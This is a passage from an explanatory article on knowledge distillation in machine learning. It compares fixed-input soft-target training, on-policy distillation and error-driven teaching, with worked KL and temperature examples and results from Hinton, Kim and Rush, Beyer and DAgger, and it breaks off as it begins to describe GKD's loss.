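# Knowledge distillation and adaptive teaching: fixed inputs, student outputs and inputs chosen from errors

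## Teachers, students and who chooses the training inputs

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning technique in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, often much smaller. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and students with 77, 250 and 800 million, the smallest of which was 38 times smaller than the teacher.

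The main reason to distill a large model into a small one is that the small one takes less computation to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that training has to extract structure from very large datasets but can run slowly and use enormous amounts of computation, whereas a model in use has to answer many people quickly and with little computation. It therefore makes sense to train a large model first and then train a small one on its outputs. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adds that a small model is easier to keep up to date and can run on its owner's machines, which helps with privacy and security.

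Hinton and colleagues thought of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than as its parameter values. On this view, the student can differ internally from the teacher as long as it gives similar outputs. But the mapping covers far more inputs than any training run can include, so someone has to choose which ones to train the student on. The main approaches to distillation differ mostly in how this choice is made.

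### Measuring the gap between teacher and student

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

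$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

(Dividing the logits by a number above one, called the temperature, before this step makes the probabilities flatter.) An image classifier does the same with categories instead of tokens.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and the text so far is "She went to work by". The teacher's logits are 3.91 for "bus", 3.89 for "train" and 0 for "piano", so the softmax gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. There are two students, and neither can match these probabilities exactly. One spreads its probability evenly over the three tokens, and the other puts nearly all of it on "bus".

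| Model | bus | train | piano | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Even student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One-sided student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The last two columns hold the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, the usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when they agree, and it comes in two directions. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's,

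$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. They rank the students in opposite orders. Under forward KL the one-sided student does worse, almost entirely because it almost never produces "train", which the teacher produces half the time. Under reverse KL the even student does worse, because it produces "piano" a third of the time and the teacher gives that token a very low probability. Forward KL is therefore often called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". When a student cannot copy its teacher exactly, forward KL pushes it to cover everything the teacher might produce, while reverse KL pushes it to settle on something the teacher would produce. Neither is right in general. The one-sided student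 suits someone who wants one sensible sentence, but not someone who wants the teacher's variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

Most training code computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. As Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, this equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. For the even student, that is 0.36 + 0.74 = 1.10. Training the student does not change the teacher's entropy, so minimising cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities is equivalent to minimising forward KL. The teacher's full probabilities are called soft targets when used as training labels in this way.

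### One objective, three sources of inputs

The table measures the gap at a single input. Distillation minimises the average gap over many:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\Big[ D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid s),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \Big]$$

Here $s$ is an input, $d$ is the distribution the inputs come from, $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at that input, $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, and $D$ is a measure of the gap between those probabilities, such as forward or reverse KL. The most important symbol for this section is $d$. Song and Zheng use a slightly more general version of the formula, which also gives each input a weight, to put many methods into one framework.

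An image classifier's input is a picture. A language model predicts one token at a time, and its input for each prediction is the prefix, which consists of the prompt (the user's question or instruction) and any tokens written after it so far. A 500-token answer therefore involves 500 inputs, and only the first is the prompt alone.

In fixed-input distillation, the student trains on prefixes of recorded answers. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the teacher's recorded answer might begin "17 × 20 = 340" and go on to reach 408. The prompt and prefixes exist before the student's training starts, and nothing the student does changes them. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), the experimenters keep a dataset's original prompts, have the teacher answer each one once, and reuse the answers for students of several sizes. People can also write the recorded text, with the teacher supplying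 only the probabilities. Hinton and colleagues use the name "transfer set" for the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher.

Suppose the student now writes its own answer and begins with the mistake "17 × 20 = 320". No recorded answer begins this way, so fixed-input training gives no direct guidance on how to continue. On-policy distillation does, because the teacher gives its next-token probabilities after the student's own text, including any mistakes. (In reinforcement learning, the model choosing the tokens is called the "policy", and a complete output it generates is a rollout.) The prompt, however, is the same as before. In Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, the student generates new outputs at every step, but the prompts come from a dataset collected beforehand, as is usual.

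A third option, error-driven teaching, is to find something the student does badly, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, and write more questions of that kind. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which the current student answers a pool of questions, a selection rule picks some of them (for instance those on which the student was least certain), and the teacher writes and answers a new question modelled on each. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests teacher and student topic by topic and has the teacher write material for topics where the student lags well behind. In both cases the student's weaknesses determine the prompts, but the student trains on answers the teacher wrote.

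| Approach | Who chooses the prompts | Who writes the prefixes | What signal returns | Logits required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-input distillation | The designer, in advance | The teacher or people, in advance | The teacher's probabilities at each token, or only its text | Only for soft targets |
| On-policy distillation | Usually the designer, in advance | The current student | Usually the teacher's probabilities at each token; sometimes one score per answer | Usually: the teacher's probabilities at least for the student's tokens |
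| Error-driven teaching | The teacher or a selection rule, guided by the current student's failures | Usually the teacher | Usually a worked answer in text | Usually not |

On-policy distillation and error-driven teaching both adapt the input to the student. On-policy distillation does this by using prefixes that the student writes, and error-driven teaching does it by choosing prompts that target the student's errors. The objective allows a designer to combine the two.

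The boundaries are also less clear in practice. Agarwal and colleagues' method includes a setting for the fraction of training outputs that the student writes, which can be anywhere from none to all. Song and Zheng reserve "on-policy" for text from the current student, so an answer the student wrote a thousand updates ago is now off-policy. Having the teacher score that answer again updates the feedback, but the inputs still come from an earlier version of the student. They also distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", which describes learning from a fixed collection, whoever wrote it.

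### Choice of input and richness of feedback

A method can be on-policy, meaning that it trains on the student's own text, without giving detailed feedback, though the term is commonly used as if it implied both. Thinking Machines separate the two properties by sorting three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of answers supplied to it, uses text from elsewhere and provides a signal at every token. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own text but typically returns a single verdict on the whole answer, such as right or wrong. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text and provides a signal at every token. If it beats reinforcement learning, the richer feedback could explain why, but the choice of inputs could not, since both methods train on text the student generated.

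The amount of feedback a teacher gives can vary even at the same prefix. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels: the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, for each of the student's $k$ most likely tokens, and for every token in the vocabulary. The first takes the least computation and is the most common.

The one-sided student from the example shows what is missing from the least demanding level of feedback, which scores only the token the student wrote. The student gives "bus" a probability of 0.98, so it almost always writes "bus". The teacher gives it only 0.50, so the feedback is negative and the update lowers the logit for "bus". But the feedback contains no information on what should replace it. As Song and Zheng explain, such an update raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to the student's existing probabilities.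 Here those are equal, so "piano" is raised as much as "train". An update from reverse KL over the full vocabulary would raise "train" about seven times as strongly. The two updates agree when averaged over a great many samples, because the student occasionally writes "train" and gets strong positive feedback, but the single-token update is much noisier.

If the inputs are fixed and the teacher supplies only text, the student receives "bus" or "train" but not their probabilities, 0.50 and 0.49. The soft target becomes a label with all its weight on one token, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Over many answers to the same prompt, "bus" would still appear about half the time, so the student is trained toward the same probabilities but gets less information from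 each example.

The strongest commercial models normally give users access only to their text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that token-by-token matching needs the teacher's next-token probabilities and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) shared by teacher and student. Such "black-box" teachers usually offer neither, but on-policy methods are still possible. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a version in which the feedback on the student's current rollouts comes entirely from text the teacher has written. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, built one by training a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student then trains on fully on-policy inputs to raise the discriminator's score, which gives it only one number per answer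 as feedback.

The direction of the KL is another independent choice. Many people associate fixed-input distillation with forward KL and on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, attribute this partly to sampling, because teacher-written tokens give an unbiased estimate of forward KL and student-written tokens give one of reverse KL. When the full vocabulary is available at each prefix, either direction works with either source of text. An experiment that changes more than one of the text source, the KL direction and the amount of feedback cannot show which change made the difference.

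### What "sample efficiency" and "transfer" can mean

Claims about these methods often take the form that one needs fewer examples than another. Kessler and colleagues give a definition. Let $\text{perf}(n)$ be the expected performance of a student trained on $n$ examples that a given method selected. The method's sample complexity at a target level $\tau$ is the smallest $n$ that reaches it:

$$N(\tau) = \min\{\, n : \text{perf}(n) \ge \tau \,\}$$

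One method is more efficient than another at target level $\tau$ if its $N(\tau)$ is lower. The method that is more efficient at a modest target may be less efficient at a high one.

The formula does not specify what $n$ counts, which is a serious ambiguity for language models. Thinking Machines trained a student on one mathematics prompt for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts at each step, and approximately matched the teacher's performance. Here $n$ is 1 if it counts prompts, 5,120 if it counts answers the teacher scored, and far more if it counts prefixes. Even at 100 tokens per answer, there would be about half a million prefixes, though many of the early ones would coincide. Using only one prompt is impressive, but we can infer very little from this result about how many teacher queries a student needs.

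The number of examples used in an error-driven method may not reflect the work of choosing them. In one selection rule that Kessler and colleagues test, the teacher answers each candidate question and then grades the student's answer against its own. Only the selected questions lead to new training data, but the teacher has to process all the candidates. In fixed-input distillation, one set of recorded answers can serve many students, so the number of teacher queries per student falls with each reuse. A claim of efficiency therefore needs a stated unit (prompts, tokens, teacher queries, training steps or total computation), since reducing one may increase another.

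"Transfer" also has several meanings. In the narrowest sense, it means that the student does well on new examples of the task it trained on. It can also mean success on kinds of input that training left out, as when a student model trained by Hinton and colleagues recognised a handwritten digit absent from its transfer set. Piskorz and colleagues separately measure accuracy on unseen questions from the training task, accuracy on harder variants of an arithmetic puzzle, and the change in average score on seven benchmarks unrelated to the training. The benchmarks measure how well the student keeps its earlier abilities, which can decline even as its accuracy on the training task improves.

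A student that closely matches its teacher may inherit the teacher's mistakes. Some of what it learns from the teacher is also unwanted. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, which deals with agents that operate web pages, observes that a teacher's text contains both its decisions, such as which button to click, and its writing style. A student trained on that text has to learn both together, and a significant part of a small student's learning goes toward the phrasing.

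## The case for soft targets on a fixed set of inputs

Fixed-input distillation goes back at least to 2006, when Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published *Model Compression*. They wanted to replace ensembles, which average the predictions of many separately trained models. Ensembles are accurate but take a lot of computation to run, because every member has to process every input. According to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015), the three researchers collected or created a large set of unlabelled inputs, had the ensemble label them, and trained a single neural network on the result. The network was unlikely to overfit (learn patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones), because the ensemble could label as many inputs as they could find.

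Finding the inputs was the hard part, because most random inputs look nothing like real data. Their method, MUNGE, makes artificial inputs by recombining real ones. The open-source implementation *Model Compression and MUNGE* takes a dataset, the number of artificial examples to make, a swap probability and a noise setting. For each example, the algorithm finds its nearest neighbour and goes through their attributes one at a time. With the chosen probability, it swaps the two values and adds noise in proportion to the difference between them. If one example has 0.2 for some attribute and its neighbour has 0.3, the first might receive a value drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Close neighbours get little noise, so the artificial examples stay near the real data.

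Papamakarios later measured how much the inputs matter. The teacher was an ensemble that correctly classified 98.7% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The student had a tenth as many hidden units as one member of the ensemble. It trained on real images, on images from a generative model fitted to the real ones, or on random noise.

| Student's training inputs | Accuracy, full training set | Accuracy, a tenth of it |
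|---|---|---|
| Real images, true labels, no teacher | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Real images, ensemble's labels | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Generated images, ensemble's labels | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Random noise, ensemble's labels | 92.0% | 85.0% |

A student can learn to read 92% of digits from noise, which is remarkable. But the second column matters more to the case for soft targets, and its results are not encouraging. With a tenth of the images, replacing the true labels with the ensemble's probabilities raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Generating new images added another two points. The ensemble's labels did improve the student's probabilities, but most of the gain in accuracy came from having more inputs. One likely reason the soft targets added so little accuracy is that a good digit classifier is almost certain about nearly every image, so its probabilities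 hardly differ from ordinary labels.

### Raising the temperature

Hinton and colleagues set out to solve this problem in 2015. They give the example of two handwritten 2s. For the first, the teacher's probability is $10^{-6}$ for "3" and $10^{-9}$ for "7", and for the second these two numbers are swapped. These probabilities contain information about which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they have almost no effect on the cross-entropy loss. Caruana and his collaborators had avoided the problem by training the student to match the teacher's logits directly. Hinton and colleagues instead divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

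$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $v_i$ and $z_i$ are the teacher's and student's logits for class $i$. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

Suppose the teacher's logits for an image of a 2 are 8 for "2", −2 for "3" and −6 for "7", and the student's are 6, −3 and −3. The student has learned that the image is a 2, but not that it looks more like a 3 than a 7. The gradient of the loss $C$ with respect to each of the student's logits is

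$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i).$$

Training moves a logit opposite to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit. The table gives the values for "2", "3" and "7" in that order, with the gradients multiplied by $T^2$.

| Temperature | Teacher's probabilities | Student's probabilities | Gradient × $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.0000008 | 0.99975, 0.00012, 0.00012 | −0.0002, +0.0001, +0.0001 |
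| 4 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.83, 0.09, 0.09 | −0.29, +0.05, +0.24 |
| 20 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 | −0.72, −0.16, +0.88 |
| Very high | all near 0.33 | all near 0.33 | −0.67, −0.33, +1.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the student has almost nothing left to learn from this image. At 20, training pushes the logit for "7" down strongly and raises the logit for "3", which is below the teacher's. At low temperatures, training lowers the logit for "3" even further, because the student's probability for "3" is too high.

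When the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second term to the loss. With $H$ for cross-entropy, $y$ for the correct label and $w$ for the weight on it, the mixed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + w\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big).$$

The superscripts give the temperature. A small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and they found that it helps if the student's errors lean toward the right answer. Results were generally best when the correct labels had a considerably lower weight than the soft targets.

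The factor of $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance. Raising the temperature shrinks the soft-target gradient because the formula divides by $T$ and because the probabilities of both models move toward uniform, which brings them closer together. Going from a temperature of 20 to 40 would therefore cut the gradient to about a quarter, while the term for the correct label, always at a temperature of 1, would stay the same. Multiplying by $T^2$ roughly cancels this, so an experimenter can try different temperatures without finding a new $w$ each time. The first row of the table shows that the cancellation fails badly when the temperature is low and both models are confident.

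### Matching logits as a special case

The last row of the table follows from a short derivation. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so we can shift each model's logits to average zero, as they already do in the example. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{x/T}$ is close to $1 + x/T$. Over $N$ classes these terms add up to $N$, because the logits cancel out, so the probabilities are approximately

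$$q_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(1 + \frac{z_i}{T}\Big), \qquad p_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(1 + \frac{v_i}{T}\Big).$$

Putting these into the gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$. So distillation at a very high temperature amounts to minimising the squared difference between the logits, which makes Caruana's approach the high-temperature limit of distillation. In the example, the difference for "7" is −3 − (−6) = 3, and dividing by three classes gives the +1.00 in the table.

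Whether a high temperature works best depends on the student. At lower temperatures, training mostly ignores logits far below the average. The teacher's own training barely constrained these logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also contain useful information. Hinton and colleagues tested this by experiment. With at least 300 units in each of the student's two hidden layers, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures from 2.5 to 4 were clearly best, which suggests that a very small student learns better when training ignores the most negative logits.

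### The 2015 experiments

In their first experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on all 60,000 MNIST training images. They shifted the images by up to two pixels and used dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. This network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. It trained only on unshifted images, so some of what the teacher had learned from shifted images must have reached it through the soft targets. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network would probably have made fewer than 146 errors if it had been trained with dropout and shifted images.

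They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87% of the threes despite never having seen one in training. Most of its errors occurred because its learned bias for "3", a number added to that class's logit whatever the image, was much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors and left only 14 on threes, an accuracy of 98.6% on that digit. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so the corrected figures are somewhat optimistic. The student could recognise threes because the teacher had assigned some probability of "3" to many images of other digits. In a harsher test, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, but lowering the biases for those two digits reduced this to 13.2%.

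The baseline in the speech experiments was a slightly outdated version of the model that Android voice search used. The model had about 85 million parameters and was trained on some 2,000 hours of English speech. It classified short frames of sound into 14,000 categories and was right 58.9% of the time. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of ten such models, trained from different random starting points, raised this to 61.1%. A single distilled student of the same size as the baseline reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the improvement with a tenth of the computation. The share of words that the whole system got wrong fell from 10.9% to 10.7% with either the ensemble or the student.

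The most striking result for sample efficiency came from training on only 3% of the speech data, or about 20 million frames.

| Training data and labels | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|
| All data, hard labels | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% of data, hard labels | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% of data, soft targets | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard labels, test accuracy reached 44.5% and then fell sharply, so training had to be stopped early. With soft targets, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping. But the soft targets came from a model trained on all of the data. The experiment shows that a student can need far fewer examples once a good teacher exists. It does not show that the teacher and student together need less data than ordinary training.

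### Why soft targets make training less noisy

A soft target contains more information than a hard label. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture to which the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The hard label is just "cat". In simple cases the difference is large. Each exact probability from a linear two-class model gives one equation for the model's weights, so a few well-chosen inputs can determine all the weights.

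Soft targets also reduce noise in the gradient. Suppose a blurred digit has a true probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being an 8, and the student currently gives 0.6 and 0.4. The gradient for the logit for 3 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 if the recorded label is "3" and +0.6 if it is "8". The average is −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Training with the true probabilities gives the same average, −0.1, every time. With hard labels, it would take 21 independent labels of the same image to reduce the standard deviation of the average gradient to 0.1, the size of the gradient itself.

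Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, turned this into a general result. Training minimises the average loss on $N$ sampled examples in the hope that it is close to the expected loss on new ones. With hard labels, the variance of that average for a given student is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}(\ell \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big]\Big),$$

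where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $x$ is its input. The second term comes from the luck of which label each input received, and using the true class probabilities removes it. So the variance can never be higher with those probabilities than with hard labels, and it is strictly lower unless the luck of the label makes no difference to the loss, for instance because every label is certain. The first term comes from the luck of which inputs were in the sample. Soft targets do nothing about that, which fits Papamakarios's finding that new images helped when better labels did not.

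Menon and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. Soft targets made a linear classifier noticeably more accurate when it had few training examples, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew toward 500. In a simulation in *Learning with Confidence* (2024), soft labels also gave more accurate estimates of the model's parameters at every sample size, with a larger advantage when one class was rare.

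Real teachers do not know the true probabilities. For a teacher with estimates $p_t$ in place of the true $p^*$, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the student's training loss by

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\big[p_t(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p_t(x) - p^*(x)\|\Big)^2,$$

where $\ell(f(x))$ lists the student's loss for each possible label. More examples shrink the first term but not the second. This makes soft targets most attractive when examples are scarce. With enough of them, hard labels average out to the truth, whereas the teacher's errors remain. The bound assumes that teacher and student train on separate samples, while in most of the 2015 experiments the student reused the teacher's own training data.

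Accuracy is therefore also a poor guide to a teacher's quality. Menon and colleagues built a set of artificial teachers that all chose the same answers but had better or worse probabilities, and the student's accuracy rose and fell with the quality of those probabilities. (The most accurate teacher can be a worse choice for other reasons too, including a large difference in size between teacher and student.) They also explain the benefit of temperature differently, arguing that neural networks are often overconfident and a higher temperature makes their probabilities more realistic. When they distilled one image classifier into a smaller one, the teacher's probabilities were best at a temperature of 2 and the student's accuracy was highest at 3. This explanation is incomplete for the 2015 method, which divides the student's logits by the same temperature. A student that matched its teacher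 perfectly under that method would be just as overconfident once the temperature returned to 1.

Fang and colleagues describe the mixed loss in Bayesian terms, with the teacher's predictions as prior information about what the student should predict. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the teacher, and leaving temperature aside, the loss for one example is a constant plus

$$-\sum_k (y_k + \lambda p_k)\log q_k.$$

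This is the loss we would get from one observed label plus $\lambda$ extra labels divided in the teacher's proportions. With $\lambda = 1$, the picture of the cat counts as 1.72 cats, 0.20 foxes, 0.06 dogs and 0.02 rabbits. $\lambda$ should depend on how reliable the teacher is. Few teachers are equally reliable on all inputs, so Fang and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ should ideally vary from input to input.

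### Distilling whole sequences

A translation system also predicts one word at a time, but what matters is the whole sentence. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two ways of distilling such a system. Word-level distillation applies the 2015 method at each position of a human translation, so the student learns the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Sequence-level distillation tries to match the teacher's probabilities over complete translations $\mathbf{t}$ of a source sentence $\mathbf{s}$:

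$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\mathbf{t}} p_T(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{s}) \log p_\theta(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{s})$$

There are far too many possible translations to compute this sum, so Kim and Rush kept only the teacher's most probable translation. They approximated it with beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step. They trained a teacher, had it translate every source sentence in the training set, and then trained the student on those translations in the ordinary way.

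They tested this on about four million English–German sentence pairs, with a teacher of 221 million parameters and a student of 84 million. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step.

| Model | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student alone | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 |
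| Student, sequence-level distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The method without soft targets won by a wide margin, so lower variance from richer labels cannot be the explanation. Kim and Rush suggest that human translations vary too much for a small model to imitate, and that the teacher's output lets the student concentrate on one good translation of each sentence. Their measurements support this. The distilled student gave its greedy translation an average of 16.9% of its total probability, compared with 0.9% for a student trained without distillation. It also became much worse at predicting the human translations word by word, even as its own translations improved. In a smaller test with 90,000 Thai–English pairs, combining the word-level and sequence-level methods did better than either alone, so soft targets may still help when data is scarce.

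Because the student's best translation was now easy to find, the student hardly needed beam search. With greedy decoding, it translated 1,051 words per second on a GPU, compared with 102 for the teacher with beam search. The smaller model accounted for less than a factor of two of this speedup, and the rest came from dropping beam search.

These translation models are long obsolete, but the procedure is still used. Fang and colleagues describe training on a teacher's decoded output as a common approximation for large language models. It also works when the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text.

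### Long training on the same altered images

In image classification, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (*Knowledge distillation*, 2021) obtained some of the best results for soft targets by changing how the student trained. Image classifiers usually train on altered copies of each picture, such as random crops. Running the teacher once on each original picture and reusing its answer for every copy saves computation, but a crop may contain only a dog's tail, while the recorded probabilities describe the whole dog.

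Beyer and colleagues compared using precomputed teacher answers with giving teacher and student the same crop each time. They also tried blending pairs of images in random proportions. The blended pictures have no obvious correct label, but the teacher still gives probabilities for them. On a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures, the students with precomputed answers matched their targets much more closely in training but did worse on new pictures. Students did better when they saw the same crops as the teacher, and blending helped further. On the smaller datasets, the students kept improving for far longer than people normally train a classifier, and showed no overfitting even after a million passes through the data.

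They then distilled a large network into a ResNet-50, a standard small network that needed about a tenth of the computation to run. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, the teacher's accuracy was 83.0%. The student reached 80.3% after 300 passes through the data, 81.5% after 1,200 and 82.3% after 9,600. Accuracy does not measure how often the two models made the same predictions. With a stronger pair of teachers, the student reached 82.8%, which was then a record for a ResNet-50 and 4.4 points above an earlier ResNet-50 from the same family as the teacher. Training just as long on ordinary labels gave much worse results and led to overfitting, so longer training alone does not explain the gain.

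This makes it harder to compute the teacher's answers just once, because using one answer per picture failed in the experiments. The student doesn't affect the inputs, but 9,600 passes over 1.28 million pictures still means running the teacher on about 12 billion different images. In principle, someone could save those answers with a record of each crop and blend, and other people could then reuse them.

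The benefit of very long training does not seem to extend to language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that when a student trains on a large number of tokens, distillation from the best teacher for that student only matches ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and any other teacher gives a worse result. We should expect this if soft targets mainly make up for a shortage of data. Beyer and colleagues' students saw the same pictures thousands of times, and hard labels do worst under that kind of repetition.

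### Computing the answers once

Fixed inputs are practical because the teacher can finish its work before the student's training begins. The two models never have to be in memory together, and they can run on different machines. Someone can check the teacher's recorded answers and remove bad ones before any student learns from them. The same answers can train several students, including ones designed later, and can be shared with people who could not afford to run the teacher. A method that adapts to the student loses much of this advantage, because each new student needs new answers and its training has to wait for the teacher.

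However, soft targets make the recorded answers much larger. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, saving every probability at two bytes takes 200 kilobytes per prefix, or 100 megabytes for a 500-token answer whose text would fit in a few kilobytes. Storing only the most likely tokens saves most of that space but loses the rest of the distribution. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026), which deals with sending image-training data in as few bytes as possible, tested smaller substitutes. One gave every image in a class the average of the teacher's probabilities for that class, and another used random soft labels with similar statistics. Neither did better than plain hard labels. This suggests that much of the value of soft targets lies in the differences between images of the same class, such as which 2s look like 3s, and these differences take the most space to store.

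## The case for feedback on the student's own outputs

Training on recorded answers doesn't prepare a student for its own mistakes. If the student writes "17 × 20 = 320" instead of 340, it has to continue from text that contains the error, and none of the recorded answers show how to do that. Researchers often call this mismatch between training and use "exposure bias". Thinking Machines compares learning from recorded answers to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

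### DAgger

The standard remedy comes from robotics and games. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In one test, a program steered a kart around a track that floated in space, so the kart could fall off. A human player demonstrated the correct steering. When the program trained only on the human's laps, the kart kept falling off, and adding more laps did not help. The laps were nearly all alike and contained little about how to recover from a mistake.

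Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has the learner drive while the expert supplies the correct actions:

1. The expert performs the task. Record each situation and the expert's action, and train a first policy on these pairs.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
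5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

With one lap of about 1,000 situations per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and after 15 it never did.

A second test used the game Super Mario Bros., with a planning algorithm as the expert. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A program trained on the planner's play often ended up pressed against an obstacle, with no example of how to get out. A program trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labelled those situations and the program learned to escape.

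DAgger also has an optional setting, $\beta$, for how often the expert acts in place of the learner during data collection. With $\beta$ halved each round, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. A full stage is about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional help got Mario unstuck in places where DAgger would otherwise have collected thousands of nearly identical examples.

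The third test of DAgger is the closest to language modelling. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as part of the next input. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is much smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input. How much a learner gains from training on its own behaviour depends on how much its mistakes change its next inputs. In theory, the expected number of mistakes under ordinary imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps.

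### Two versions for language models

For a language model, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. A teacher model is also a more convenient expert than a human driver, since it can give probabilities for every token at every prefix. ImitKD, a 2020 method, trained students on a mixture of recorded text and their own outputs. In 2023, two groups separately extended the idea.

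Agarwal and colleagues called their method Generalized Knowledge Distillation, or GKD. Its loss is

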